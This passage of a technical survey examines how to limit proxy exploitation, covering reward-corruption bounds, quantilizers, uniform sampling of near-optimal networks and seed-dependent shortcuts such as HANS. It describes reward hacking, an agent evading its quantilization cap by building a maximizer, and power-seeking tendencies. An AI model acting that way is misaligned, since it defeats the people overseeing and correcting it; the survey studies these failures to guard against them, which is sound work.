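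They measure performance by *regret*, the true reward that an agent loses compared with one that knows the true rewards. If any pattern of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent. A better result therefore needs assumptions, and theirs are:

- At most $m$ of the $N$ states are corrupt.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- It can stay in any state for as long as it likes.
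- For every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the states have a true reward below $\delta$. At least half of the states, for example, have a true reward of at least 0.5.

The agent visits every state, picks one uniformly at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. Corruption does the most harm when it inflates rewards. At least $(1-\delta)N$ states then qualify, and at most $m$ of them are corrupt, with a true reward of 0 at worst. The expected true reward per step is therefore at least

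$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{m}{(1-\delta)N}\right).$$

Raising $\delta$ increases the reward from honest states but leaves fewer of them to dilute the corrupt ones. The best compromise is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{m/N}$, which gives

$$\text{long-run regret per step} \;\le\; 1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{m/N}\right)^2.$$

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the threshold is 0.97 and the regret is at most 0.06. The bound rises to 0.19 with 1% corrupt and 0.53 with 10%. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can have a regret close to 1. The same is true of an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward, because it still picks whichever observed value looks best and cannot check whether the state that produced it is corrupt.

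Everitt and colleagues note that randomizing wouldn't help if the environment placed the corrupt states at random, as in the earlier case of exploits scattered through the ranking. They compare their agent to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on average but slow for certain orderings of its input. Shuffling the list first doesn't help if the order is already random, but it prevents any particular list from being slow every time. Similarly, choosing a state at random prevents any arrangement of the corrupt states from reliably leading the agent to one.

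This protection matters even when nobody is trying to trick the agent. Because inflated rewards are high, an agent that seeks the highest reward goes to the corrupt states as reliably as if an opponent had placed them in its path. The probability $p$ that the top scorer is an exploit is then far above the exploit share $s$.

The random choice has to be among states rather than actions. In another of their examples, one action leads to an uncorrupted state with a reward just below 1, while many actions lead to a corrupt state that appears to give exactly 1. An agent using the common *softmax* rule, which picks actions at random but favours those with higher estimated value, spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state because so many actions lead there. Choosing between the two states with equal probability halves the loss.

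Drawing among high-reward policies can fail in the same way, because the policies may all lead to the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore also define an agent that draws among policies whose rewards come from separate sets of states. This agent doesn't need to be able to stay in one state, but it has to estimate the value of every policy, and they consider it unsuitable for practical use.

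### The reference policy and the choice of $q$

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on the quality of its reference policy. If people exploit the proxy in 5% of their actions, a quantilizer with $q = 0.05$ may exploit it every time. Even if the people are trustworthy, the quantilizer usually has to use a model that imitates them, and Carey notes that this model learns from a limited sample of their behaviour. Suppose people exploit the proxy once in 10,000 actions, but the model does so once in 100. The bound on a 0.01-quantilizer's chance of exploiting the proxy then rises from 1% to 100%. Ranking by the proxy makes this worse because it selects the model's mistakes whenever they score well.

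Given a good model, one can build a quantilizer by drawing, for example, 1,000 actions from it and choosing at random among the ten with the highest scores. An action $a$ appears $1{,}000\,\pi_0(a)$ times on average, and the final choice picks each copy with a probability of at most one tenth, so no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the model. But this method needs more samples as $q$ shrinks, and it is unclear how to train a model to quantilize directly. In a newsletter discussion, an author from the research group Forethought called this an open problem.

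Choosing $q$ is difficult because the proxy score keeps improving after the true value has begun to fall. Suppose one action in 10,000 under the reference policy is an exploit with a proxy score of 10 and a true value of −20. Also suppose the proxy is exactly right for all other actions, whose values follow a standard normal distribution.

| $q$ | Exploit share | Average proxy score | Average true value |
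|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 4.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 10.0 | −20.0 |

Someone who sees only the proxy score has reason to keep lowering $q$, because doing so raises the score. Choosing $q$ well requires estimating how often the reference policy exploits the proxy and how much harm this does, and both are hard to measure when exploits are rare. *When to use quantilization* adds that if the proxy score rises only slowly as $q$ falls, the extra hidden loss can outweigh the gain as soon as $q$ drops below 1, in which case it is best to imitate the reference policy.

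The cap also limits success. Suppose people would come up with a plan that cures some disease once in a billion attempts. A 0.01-quantilizer finds such a plan at most once in ten million attempts. Finding one reliably takes a $q$ of about one in a billion, but at that $q$ the cap gives no protection against exploits that are just as rare. Quantilizing is therefore most useful when good solutions are much more common than exploits under the reference policy, and least useful for tasks that people can hardly ever do.

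### Repeated decisions

As with fresh draws of a model for every case, the risk builds up over repeated decisions. If the 0.01-quantilizer in the example above reaches its limit of 1% per draw, the chance of at least one exploit in 100 independent draws is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

The reference policy's risk over 100 draws is about 1%. Guaranteeing that the quantilizer also stays near 1% would require a risk of 0.01% per draw, which means $q = 1$, or pure imitation of the reference policy.

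A different problem arises when harm depends on a combination of decisions. If an agent quantilizes two decisions separately with $q = 1/8$, a particular pair of actions can become 64 times as likely as under the reference policy. If it instead ranks all pairs and draws from the top eighth, a pair can become at most 8 times as likely. With $T$ separate decisions, a particular sequence of actions can become up to $(1/q)^T$ times as likely.

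This is harmless if the total cost is the sum of a cost for each decision, because the expected total rises by at most a factor of $1/q$. But suppose a trading program either buys or sells each minute, and its reference policy gives both options equal chances. With $q = 1/2$, the program can take the higher-scoring option every time, and no single choice is more than twice as likely as under the reference policy. Over 20 minutes, it can produce with certainty a pattern that the reference policy would produce about once in a million attempts. If other programs react to that pattern by crashing the market, the guarantee for each trade doesn't protect against the crash.

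One solution is to draw whole plans instead of single actions. The guarantee then covers the entire plan but leaves much less room for improvement. A factor of 100 spread evenly over 100 decisions is about 1.05 per decision, so the agent must act almost exactly as the reference policy does. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* instead assumes that costs are independent across decisions, which can be false, as the trading example shows. It extends quantilizing to Markov decision processes (MDPs), a standard model of problems with many steps, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

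Long sequences also make it harder to ensure that the agent remains a quantilizer. MIRI considers an agent that might reach its goal by building a maximizer and delegating to it. If people would do this once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer does it at most once in 10,000, so any single decision is fairly safe. Over tens of thousands of decisions, building a maximizer becomes likely, and the cap doesn't apply to the maximizer. The rule gives the agent no reason to make the systems it builds quantilize too.

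### When one kind of outcome is more numerous

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, object that quantilizing doesn't remove an agent's tendency to keep its options open. They illustrate this tendency with a Pac-Man example in which the player can either die at once or survive and end up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. An agent that maximizes utility survives in four of them, because two of the three outcomes require surviving.

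A quantilizer that gives the three outcomes equal reference probabilities shows the same tendency. With $q = 1/3$, it behaves like the maximizer. With $q = 2/3$, it picks at random between the best two outcomes, so it survives every time in two of the six cases and half the time in the other four.

Their general result applies when a larger set of outcomes contains $n$ copies of a smaller set, where a copy is the smaller set with its outcomes relabelled. For any utility function, across all the ways of reassigning its values to the outcomes, a quantilizer favours the larger set at least $n$ times as often as the smaller one. The same holds for maximizing utility, for picking any option above a threshold, and even for minimizing utility. If keeping power makes many more outcomes available than giving it up, randomizing among the best outcomes will usually favour keeping power.

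This is consistent with the cap because the theorem assumes a uniform reference distribution over outcomes, which already favours the larger set before any selection. In the Pac-Man example, the reference policy itself survives two thirds of the time. A reference policy based on human behaviour could make power-seeking rare, and the cap would then keep it fairly rare. The theorem also counts all reassignments equally, while designers choose their objectives deliberately. The theorem is therefore a strong objection to treating all outcomes as equally likely, but a much weaker one to sampling from a trusted policy.

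### A cap compared with a KL limit

The KL penalty used in training language models also keeps a policy near its reference, but it limits only the average divergence. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ takes no action more than 100 times as often as its reference policy does, so its KL divergence from that policy is at most $\log(1/q)$, or 4.6. Another policy with a KL divergence of 4.6 can still take some actions far more than 100 times as often as the reference policy does.

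| Exploit's reference probability | Highest probability under a cap of 100 | Highest probability under a KL limit of 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 57% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 38% |

A KL limit alone would have to be about 0.036 to keep the probability of the first exploit below 1%. If proxy scores are normally distributed, that limit allows an average gain of only 0.27 standard deviations, compared with 2.7 from sampling the top hundredth.

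The difference is greatest for heavy-tailed errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also identifies such errors as the condition under which optimizing a measure can harm the goal. In the earlier example of Kwa and colleagues' construction, the policy stayed very close to its reference in KL divergence but multiplied the probability of outputs scoring above a million by ten trillion. Limiting the increase in any output's probability to a factor of 100 rules this out.

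Some penalties give no such protection. *When to use quantilization* discusses agents that choose the single action with the best combination of proxy score and reference probability. Because these agents put all their probability on one action, the hidden loss from that action can be unlimited when the range of actions is continuous.

A KL penalty does imply a cap if the proxy is bounded. As described earlier, the optimal policy weights outputs by $e^{U/\beta}$. If all scores lie within a range of width $B$, no output becomes more than $e^{B/\beta}$ times as likely as under the reference policy. With a range of $4.6\beta$, the factor is about 100, the same as for a 0.01-quantilizer. This cap holds for the optimal policy, which training may not reach.

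## Counting: what a typical near-optimal solution is like

Quantilizing requires a reference distribution that people have reason to trust. Without one, the obvious substitute is to treat all near-optimal solutions as equally likely, which for a neural network usually means drawing uniformly over weights. The most direct method, *guess and check*, sets all the weights at random, keeps the network if it gets every training example right, and otherwise starts again.

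Guess and check is practical only for tiny training sets. A function that answers yes-or-no questions at random gets 16 out of 16 right about once in 65,000 attempts, and 32 out of 32 about once in four billion. With ten possible answers and 600 examples, the chance of getting them all right is $10^{-600}$. Random networks differ somewhat from random functions, but the number of attempts they need also grows exponentially with the number of examples.

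In practice, people train networks by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples. A large network has vast numbers of weight settings that fit the training data perfectly. Many of them do badly on new examples, but SGD usually finds ones that do well. A common explanation is that SGD itself favours these settings. Another, the *volume hypothesis*, is that settings that do well on new examples fill most of the space of perfect fits, so almost any method that finds a perfect fit will find a good one.

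### The dispute over the volume hypothesis

An early count supported the hypothesis. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) estimated how much of a small network's weight space corresponds to each level of accuracy in classifying points arranged in spirals. The most common kind of perfect fit to the training data had very high test accuracy. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) trained networks with several gradient-free methods, including guess and check. With few training examples, these methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's.

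Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the starting weights. They trained 2,000 networks by each method to tell handwritten zeros from sevens, using 16 training examples. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check averaged 82.8%. A standard initialization, which scales the weights to the size of each layer, raised SGD's accuracy to 96.3% but hardly changed that of guess and check.

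The original weights were large, so the networks' outputs were large. Once such a network gets all the training examples right, its loss is already close to zero and SGD almost stops, which leaves some examples only just on the correct side of the boundary between the classes. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant doesn't change which class these networks choose. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fit the training data perfectly, but further training improved nearly all of them on test data. So in this setting, the perfect fits that do best on test data fill only a small part of the space.

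Because guessing takes so much computation, Peleg and Hein tested only two-class problems with at most 32 training examples. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, avoided guessing by adapting methods that physicists use to simulate molecules. Across four tasks, typical networks with low training loss generally matched or beat those that SGD found. Here "typical" means of the most common kind, which a uniform draw would almost always return. The advantage was greater in narrower networks, and in one task it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

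### Counting networks directly

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explained the disagreement. They tested this on networks small enough for their weight settings to be counted, using up to 600 training examples, far more than guess and check can handle. The base model has 75,958 weights, each plus or minus one, so it has $2^{75{,}958}$ possible settings. They write $g(A, Q)$ for the number of settings that get $A$ training examples and $Q$ test examples right. Physicists call this kind of count a *density of states*.

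A random walk through the settings would practically never come across a perfect fit. The Wang–Landau algorithm steers the walk towards rare combinations of $A$ and $Q$. At each step it proposes flipping a few weights, which would change the combination to $(A', Q')$, and accepts the change with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right).$$

The algorithm always accepts a move to a rarer combination, but accepts a move to one a thousand times as common with probability 1/1000. If it used the true counts $g$, the walk would visit all combinations equally often. Since $g$ is unknown, the estimate starts at 1 everywhere, and each visit multiplies the estimate for the current combination by a factor $f$, initially about 2.718. Once the visits are nearly even, the algorithm replaces $f$ with its square root and continues. By the end, the corrections are tiny and the estimate is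 approximately proportional to the true count. The longest run took 645 hours.

For perfect fits, the value of $Q$ at which $g$ peaks is the test accuracy of a typical network. The table compares this accuracy with the average for SGD on two ten-class datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing).

| Images and model | 30 examples: typical / SGD | 300 examples: typical / SGD | 600 examples: typical / SGD |
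|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% / 55.9% | 66.6% / 78.3% | 75.0% / 81.7% |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% / 46.2% | 70.5% / 77.0% | 72.9% / 80.0% |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% / 58.0% | 68.7% / 83.6% | 77.1% / 87.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% / 56.3% | 62.1% / 69.4% | 67.3% / 75.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% / 49.9% | 61.5% / 67.6% | 65.6% / 72.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% / 59.0% | 62.0% / 76.9% | 68.1% / 79.8% |

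For the base model on MNIST, SGD's lead falls from 27 percentage points with 30 examples to 7 with 600. The lead shrinks in all six rows between 30 and 300 examples, but between 300 and 600 it shrinks in three and grows slightly in the other three.

Full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at each step, did better than SGD. It reached 88.5% accuracy with the base model on 600 MNIST examples, so the typical perfect fit makes more than twice as many errors as it does. Gradient training beat the typical fit in every comparison, and these results don't show that the typical fit would catch up with more data.

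Data size may not be the whole explanation either. Yang and colleagues' training sets ranged from 40 points to 2,500 images, and the smallest was hardly larger than Peleg and Hein's largest. The two groups also defined a good fit differently. Guess and check accepts any network that makes no training errors, while Yang and colleagues looked at networks with low loss, and loss falls as correct answers become more confident. Low-loss networks may keep the training examples further from the boundary between classes, and Peleg and Hein found that test accuracy tended to be higher when that distance was larger.

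Networks drawn uniformly also vary little in test accuracy, because the number of networks falls off steeply on either side of the most common accuracy, and more steeply with more training data. When data are scarce, SGD returns networks that a uniform draw would almost never produce. The share of networks that exploit the proxy, measured by volume, may therefore be far from the share among networks retrained with new seeds.

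### Width and depth

The volume hypothesis attributes good generalization to the network's architecture, so width and depth should matter. The evidence on both is mixed. Peleg and Hein found that widening a network improved SGD but barely affected guess and check, while adding layers made guess and check worse. In Zhang's spiral task, typical fits improved with depth. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, the wider model's typical fit beat the base model's in five of six comparisons, and the deeper model's in three.

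In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler problem, *matrix factorization*, in which the learner recovers a matrix from a few measurements by writing it as a product of other matrices. The entries of those matrices play the role of a network's weights. They proved that generalization under guess and check falls to the level of chance as the width grows and becomes perfect as the depth grows.

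Suppose the top row of a two-by-two matrix is 2 and 4, and the bottom row is 3 and an unknown number. If the rows are proportional, the unknown number is 6. In a product of random matrices with a very large inner dimension, each entry is a sum of many random terms and the entries are practically independent, so the three known numbers don't help predict the fourth. But in a product of very many random matrices, the rows are nearly always close to proportional, so the known numbers approximately determine the fourth. Depth helps here because the true matrix has the structure that deep products tend to produce, but it could hurt with a different kind of target.

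### Simplicity bias

Most networks that people use tend towards functions with short descriptions, as Valle Pérez and colleagues found in their count for a network with seven inputs. Pakman and colleagues regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of this *simplicity bias*. They point out that whether a solution generalizes well depends on the cases used for testing, as well as on the solution and its training data.

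The bias explains how a uniform draw can generalize at all. Let $p$ be the probability that random weights compute the true rule, and consider all functions that are wrong on more than a fraction $e$ of new cases. Each of them fits $n$ independent training examples with a probability of at most $(1-e)^n$. The true rule always fits, so the perfect fits have a total probability of at least $p$. The average share of bad functions among the perfect fits is therefore at most

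$$\frac{(1-e)^n}{p}.$$

Suppose $p$ is $2^{-100}$, and a function counts as bad if it is wrong more than 10% of the time. With fewer than about 660 examples, the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. With 1,000 examples, it is less than one in a thousand trillion. A more complicated rule would make $p$ smaller, so more examples would be needed.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a result of this kind for ordinary networks with continuous weights. Suppose a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ closely approximates the true rule. A uniform draw from the perfect fits of a larger network, of width $W$ and depth $D$, then has an error rate of at most about $wdWD/n$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is because the small network can be built into the large one in very many ways, which together fill a large volume. The guarantee adapts to the smallest network that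 works, so nobody has to know which one it is.

That is a problem if the smallest one computes a shortcut. Suppose the shortcut and the honest rule both fit every training example, and that each extra bit in a rule's shortest description halves its probability under random weights. If the shortcut takes 20 bits to describe and the honest rule takes 60, the shortcut is $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) times as common among the perfect fits, and the exploit share is practically 100%. More data of the same kind doesn't change this, because both rules also fit every new example. If the lengths are swapped, the exploit share is practically zero.

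Training examples on which the shortcut fails help, but a few may not be enough, because a network can follow the shortcut and memorize the exceptions. Specifying one example out of about 1,000 takes ten bits. With three exceptions, the shortcut needs 50 bits and is still about a thousand times as common as the honest rule. With five, it needs 70 bits, and the honest rule is a thousand times as common. But if the tolerance allows five training errors, the network doesn't have to memorize anything, and the 20-bit shortcut is again far more common.

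Madhow and Wang prove that a uniform draw can generalize even when it has to fit some wrong training labels. In the proof, they add a component to the small network that memorizes the wrong labels without changing much else. This helps if the labels really are wrong, but the theorem also holds if the small network computes the shortcut and the labels treated as wrong are the correct answers where the shortcut fails.

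These studies measure ordinary generalization, in which a shortcut that works throughout the data source counts as a success, and none of them measures proxy exploitation. One could estimate an exploit share by repeating Pakman and colleagues' count with accuracy on a stress test in place of $Q$.

Work on *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalize only after much more training, comes somewhat closer. According to *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, gradient training can trap such networks in solutions that generalize badly, and typical solutions have a larger advantage there than in earlier experiments. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that already generalize on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. After memorizing noisy new data, networks sampled as typical solutions kept about 95% test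 accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a common gradient method, fell to about 75%. So typical solutions can be better in ways the initial test score did not show, although this experiment measured resistance to bad data rather than avoidance of shortcuts.

### Uniform draws and fairness

*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) examines how fair a typical model in the Rashomon set is and how it compares with the fairest one that deliberate search can find. Accuracy leaves out fairness, which people can measure directly.

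They treated a model as a list of yes-or-no decisions, one for each of $N$ people, so there are $2^N$ models. For each person $i$, they estimated the probability $p_i$ that the true answer is yes. The most accurate model says yes whenever $p_i$ is above one half. Reversing one of its decisions lowers expected accuracy by $|2p_i - 1|/N$, which is almost zero when $p_i$ is near one half and $1/N$ when $p_i$ is 0 or 1. The Rashomon set contains every model whose reversals lower expected accuracy by a total of at most $\varepsilon$.

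They used *Gibbs sampling* to draw uniformly from this set. It starts from the most accurate model and goes through the people in random order. If reversing a person's decision would keep the total cost within the tolerance, a coin flip determines whether to reverse it; otherwise, the decision stands. After many rounds, every model in the set is equally likely.

The sampled models used up nearly all of the tolerance, and Dai and colleagues prove that this must happen in large datasets if the tolerance is small. The number of models grows so fast with the tolerance that almost all of them lie close to the limit. In a dataset of 1,000 credit applicants, raising the tolerance from 0.5% to 2% increased the number of models from about $5 \times 10^{65}$ to $6 \times 10^{119}$. Someone who draws a model uniformly at a tolerance of 2% should therefore expect to lose about 2% in accuracy.

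The same crowding occurs in a network's weight space. Around a bowl-shaped minimum in $k$ dimensions, the volume of the region where the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is proportional to $\varepsilon^{k/2}$. With only 100 weights, the loss is more than $0.9\varepsilon$ above the minimum in about 99.5% of that volume.

Restricting the kind of model changes this. Dai and colleagues also fitted linear models with varied settings and kept those inside the Rashomon set. On average, these used about 40% of the tolerance in the credit data, 15% in census data on income, and 2% in health insurance data. The full set contains many lists of decisions that no ordinary training method would produce, so its typical member may be a poor guide to the models a company could choose from.

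They measured fairness by comparing how often a model gives a positive prediction to each of two groups, such as men and women. Random members of the set were far less fair than the fairest ones. In the credit data, a deliberate search found models with no gap between the groups at a tolerance of 0.4%. A tolerance below 0.5% was also enough in the insurance data, while the income data required slightly more than 2%.

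Drawing many models and keeping the fairest worked less well. In the credit data, at a tolerance of 2%, taking the fairest of 40 draws would cut the gap by 46%. In the insurance data, draws from the full set did little to reduce the gap, though draws from linear models did better. When people can measure the property they care about, searching for it directly is clearly better than hoping a random near-optimal model has it.

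A uniform draw also reverses many individual decisions. At a tolerance of 2%, a random model disagreed with the most accurate one for 12% of credit applicants on average. Dai and colleagues prove that, in large datasets, the share of models that reverse a given person's decision is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{C|2p_i - 1|}},$$

where $C$ depends on the tolerance and the data. It is about 6.4 for the credit data at 2%. A case with a 60% probability is then reversed in about 22% of models, and one with a 90% probability in fewer than 1%.

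Deliberate search reversed decisions much more often for women than for men, a disparity that random draws mostly avoided. At the 0.4% tolerance in the credit data, the model that removed the gap in positive predictions reversed the decisions of 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men. Women were the smaller group, so reversing one woman's decision changed her group's average more than reversing one man's changed his. Under random draws, the figures were 6.2% and 5.1%.

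## Retraining experiments: how shortcuts vary with the random seed

When researchers sample near-optimal models by retraining with new seeds, the exploit share is how often a run produces a model that exploits the proxy. They estimate it by training the same model many times and stress-testing the result of each run.

These experiments follow a design that D'Amour and colleagues circulated in 2020 and published in 2022. The team retrained each model with only a small change, usually a new seed, and checked that the ordinary test scores stayed nearly equal. They then ran stress tests to see how widely the results varied, whether the ordinary score predicted them, and whether the differences were systematic or just sampling noise. They expect this method to understate how much near-optimal models differ, because new seeds reach only part of the near-optimal set.

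### Lucky seeds

Training with many seeds and keeping the highest scorer is argmax selection over seeds. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, measured the gain from this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by training the same network 60,000 times. The average accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.42%, but some seeds passed 95%, which is over 10% fewer errors than the average.

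To test whether seeds that do well on some images also do well on others, Jordan ranked the runs by their accuracy on half of the test images and then compared their accuracy on the other half. On the second half, the top quarter of runs were only 0.02 percentage points more accurate than average, and the best run was no more accurate than average.

The spread in test scores combines real differences in quality with chance in which images the test contains. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong, and $n$ the number of test images. If errors on different images were independent across runs, the test error would have a variance of $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$. Jordan proves that any excess over this amount gives an unbiased estimate of the real variance:

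$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{real}} = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\operatorname{Var}(\text{test error}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right).$$

The observed standard deviation across seeds was 0.149 points, and independent errors alone would produce 0.145. Real differences in quality between seeds therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.033 points and account for only about a twentieth of the variance. If the scores are roughly normal, the best of 100 seeds will score about 0.37 points above average, but only about 0.02 points of that will reflect better quality. Picking a seed at random instead would add about two errors per 10,000 images.

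Jordan also multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001 and changed nothing else. After long training, the altered network's predictions differed from the original's on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks with entirely different seeds. This suggests that no seed is good or bad in itself, since so small a change has nearly the same effect as replacing the seed.

Keeping the best run helps when training is unstable. Jordan *fine-tuned* two sizes of the language model BERT, training the already trained models further to recognize paraphrases. Over 1,000 runs each, the real standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. For the larger model, a high score on one set of examples predicted a high score on another, so picking a run at random sacrifices real accuracy.

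Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, looked for random seeds that gave unusually good results in medical imaging. They trained four kinds of network on five kinds of image, with 50 seeds for each combination, varying only the starting weights of the last layer. Scores on the validation images, which people normally use to choose a model, predicted scores on the test images poorly. For 998 of the 1,000 runs, they could not distinguish the run from the best one for the same combination because the confidence intervals overlapped.

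That comparison is lenient, especially for small datasets. The breast ultrasound data had only 78 validation and 156 test images, and runs of one network could be up to 16 points apart in accuracy without counting as different. A paired test, which compares two runs image by image, found many more differences. For one network on abdominal CT scans, only 12% of the other runs were indistinguishable from the best on the test images. But a run that ranks first partly by luck will also look distinct in this test.

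Individual diagnoses varied with the seed even where average accuracy hardly changed. The share of images whose diagnosis depended on the seed ranged from 1.2% for one network on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. Choosing the top-scoring training run doesn't make these diagnoses less arbitrary if its lead is mostly noise.

### Real differences under changed conditions

Stress tests produced different results. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 30 of BiT, a larger classifier that had already been trained on many more photographs. They tested all the copies on distorted images and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

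| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

ResNet-50's results varied more than 20 times as much across random seeds on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Jordan's estimate of real variance, applied to 1,000 smaller networks, confirms that such differences are more than noise. The real standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object.

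Still, most of the damage is common to all runs. Pixelation lowers the average ResNet-50's score by about 56 points. If the results are roughly normal, the best of 50 runs recovers only about five of those points. A low score on distorted images also doesn't prove that a network relies on a shortcut, since distortion removes information that a solution without shortcuts would need too.

The medical experiments by D'Amour and colleagues are smaller but closer to deployment. They fine-tuned ten networks to detect eye disease from photographs of the retina and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more across the networks on the new camera than on the ordinary test, and the smaller number of images from that camera did not seem to explain the difference. Ten networks for skin conditions also varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall.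 Sampling noise was enough to explain the variation in one of the two skin types where it was most notable, but probably not in the other.

D'Amour and colleagues also studied a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. Staff usually take routine blood samples in the morning and take extra samples at other times from patients they are worried about. The timing of a test therefore partly reflects the staff's suspicion, much as surgical ink does. The researchers altered the recorded times and removed tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, then counted how many predictions changed.

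Two networks that differed only in their seeds both relied on these patterns, but often for different patients. When the alteration moved early-morning records to the evening, one network withdrew 1,700 warnings and the other withdrew 1,663, but only 646 warnings were withdrawn by both. Choosing randomly between the two networks would therefore affect which patients lost their warnings, with little effect on the total number withdrawn.

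### A shortcut in language models

The clearest evidence on shortcuts comes from *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, a common training set for this task, a sentence often implies another that reuses its words. A model can therefore score well by answering "implies" whenever the words overlap. HANS is a stress test with many pairs for which this shortcut fails. For example, "the judge thanked the clerk" does not imply "the clerk thanked the judge".

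McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test data. On HANS pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with an average of 28%. Guessing would get 50%, so the average run followed the shortcut on well over half of these pairs. On pairs where the second sentence only swapped the subject and object of the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

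Juneja and colleagues later found that these runs fall into two groups, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). One group uses sentence structure with some success, while the other treats a sentence as little more than a bag of words. The groups lie in different *basins*, low-loss regions of weight space separated by a barrier of higher loss. So retraining seems to pick a basin, and with it a strategy, at random. Without a stress test, someone could perhaps sort runs by basin but would still not know which basin holds the better strategy.

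D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT, this time varying the pretraining seed too. They pretrained five copies from scratch and fine-tuned each one 20 times, which gave 100 models. Ordinary accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, but stress test results again varied widely, and both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected them. In a separate task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, models that shared a pretraining seed tended to rely on gender stereotypes to a similar extent.

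A company that fine-tunes one downloaded pretrained model with many seeds is sampling from a narrower distribution than one that repeats the pretraining, and the exploit share may be quite different. By contrast, Jordan found that when each model is trained in a single long run, varying just one of the starting weights, the data order or the random alterations to the images produces about as much variance in accuracy as varying all three.

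When a model is retrained from random starting values, the spread of its forecasts can reflect how those values were chosen as well as the data. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with an epidemic model. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the number of people each case infects per day and $D$ is how many days a case stays infectious. If the data show growth of 10% a day, $D = 2$ with $\beta = 0.6$ fits as well as $D = 20$ with $\beta = 0.15$. With the first pair of values, at most about 1.5% of the population is infectious at once, and with the second about 30%. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model from random starting values of $D$, and the distribution of those values strongly affected the distribution of forecasts.

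### Whether the top scorer is worse

A random draw is justified only if runs vary and the top scorer is more likely than a typical run to exploit the proxy. In these experiments, the second condition would appear as a negative correlation between ordinary test scores and stress test scores. D'Amour and colleagues report the rank correlations, a selection of which follows.

| Stress test | Models | Rank correlation with ordinary score | 95% interval |
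|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 100 BERT | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Added negations | 100 BERT | 0.17 | −0.04 to 0.36 |
| Spelling errors | 100 BERT | 0.40 | 0.21 to 0.56 |
| ObjectNet | 50 ResNet-50 | 0.22 | −0.06 to 0.47 |
| ObjectNet | 30 BiT | 0.47 | 0.13 to 0.71 |

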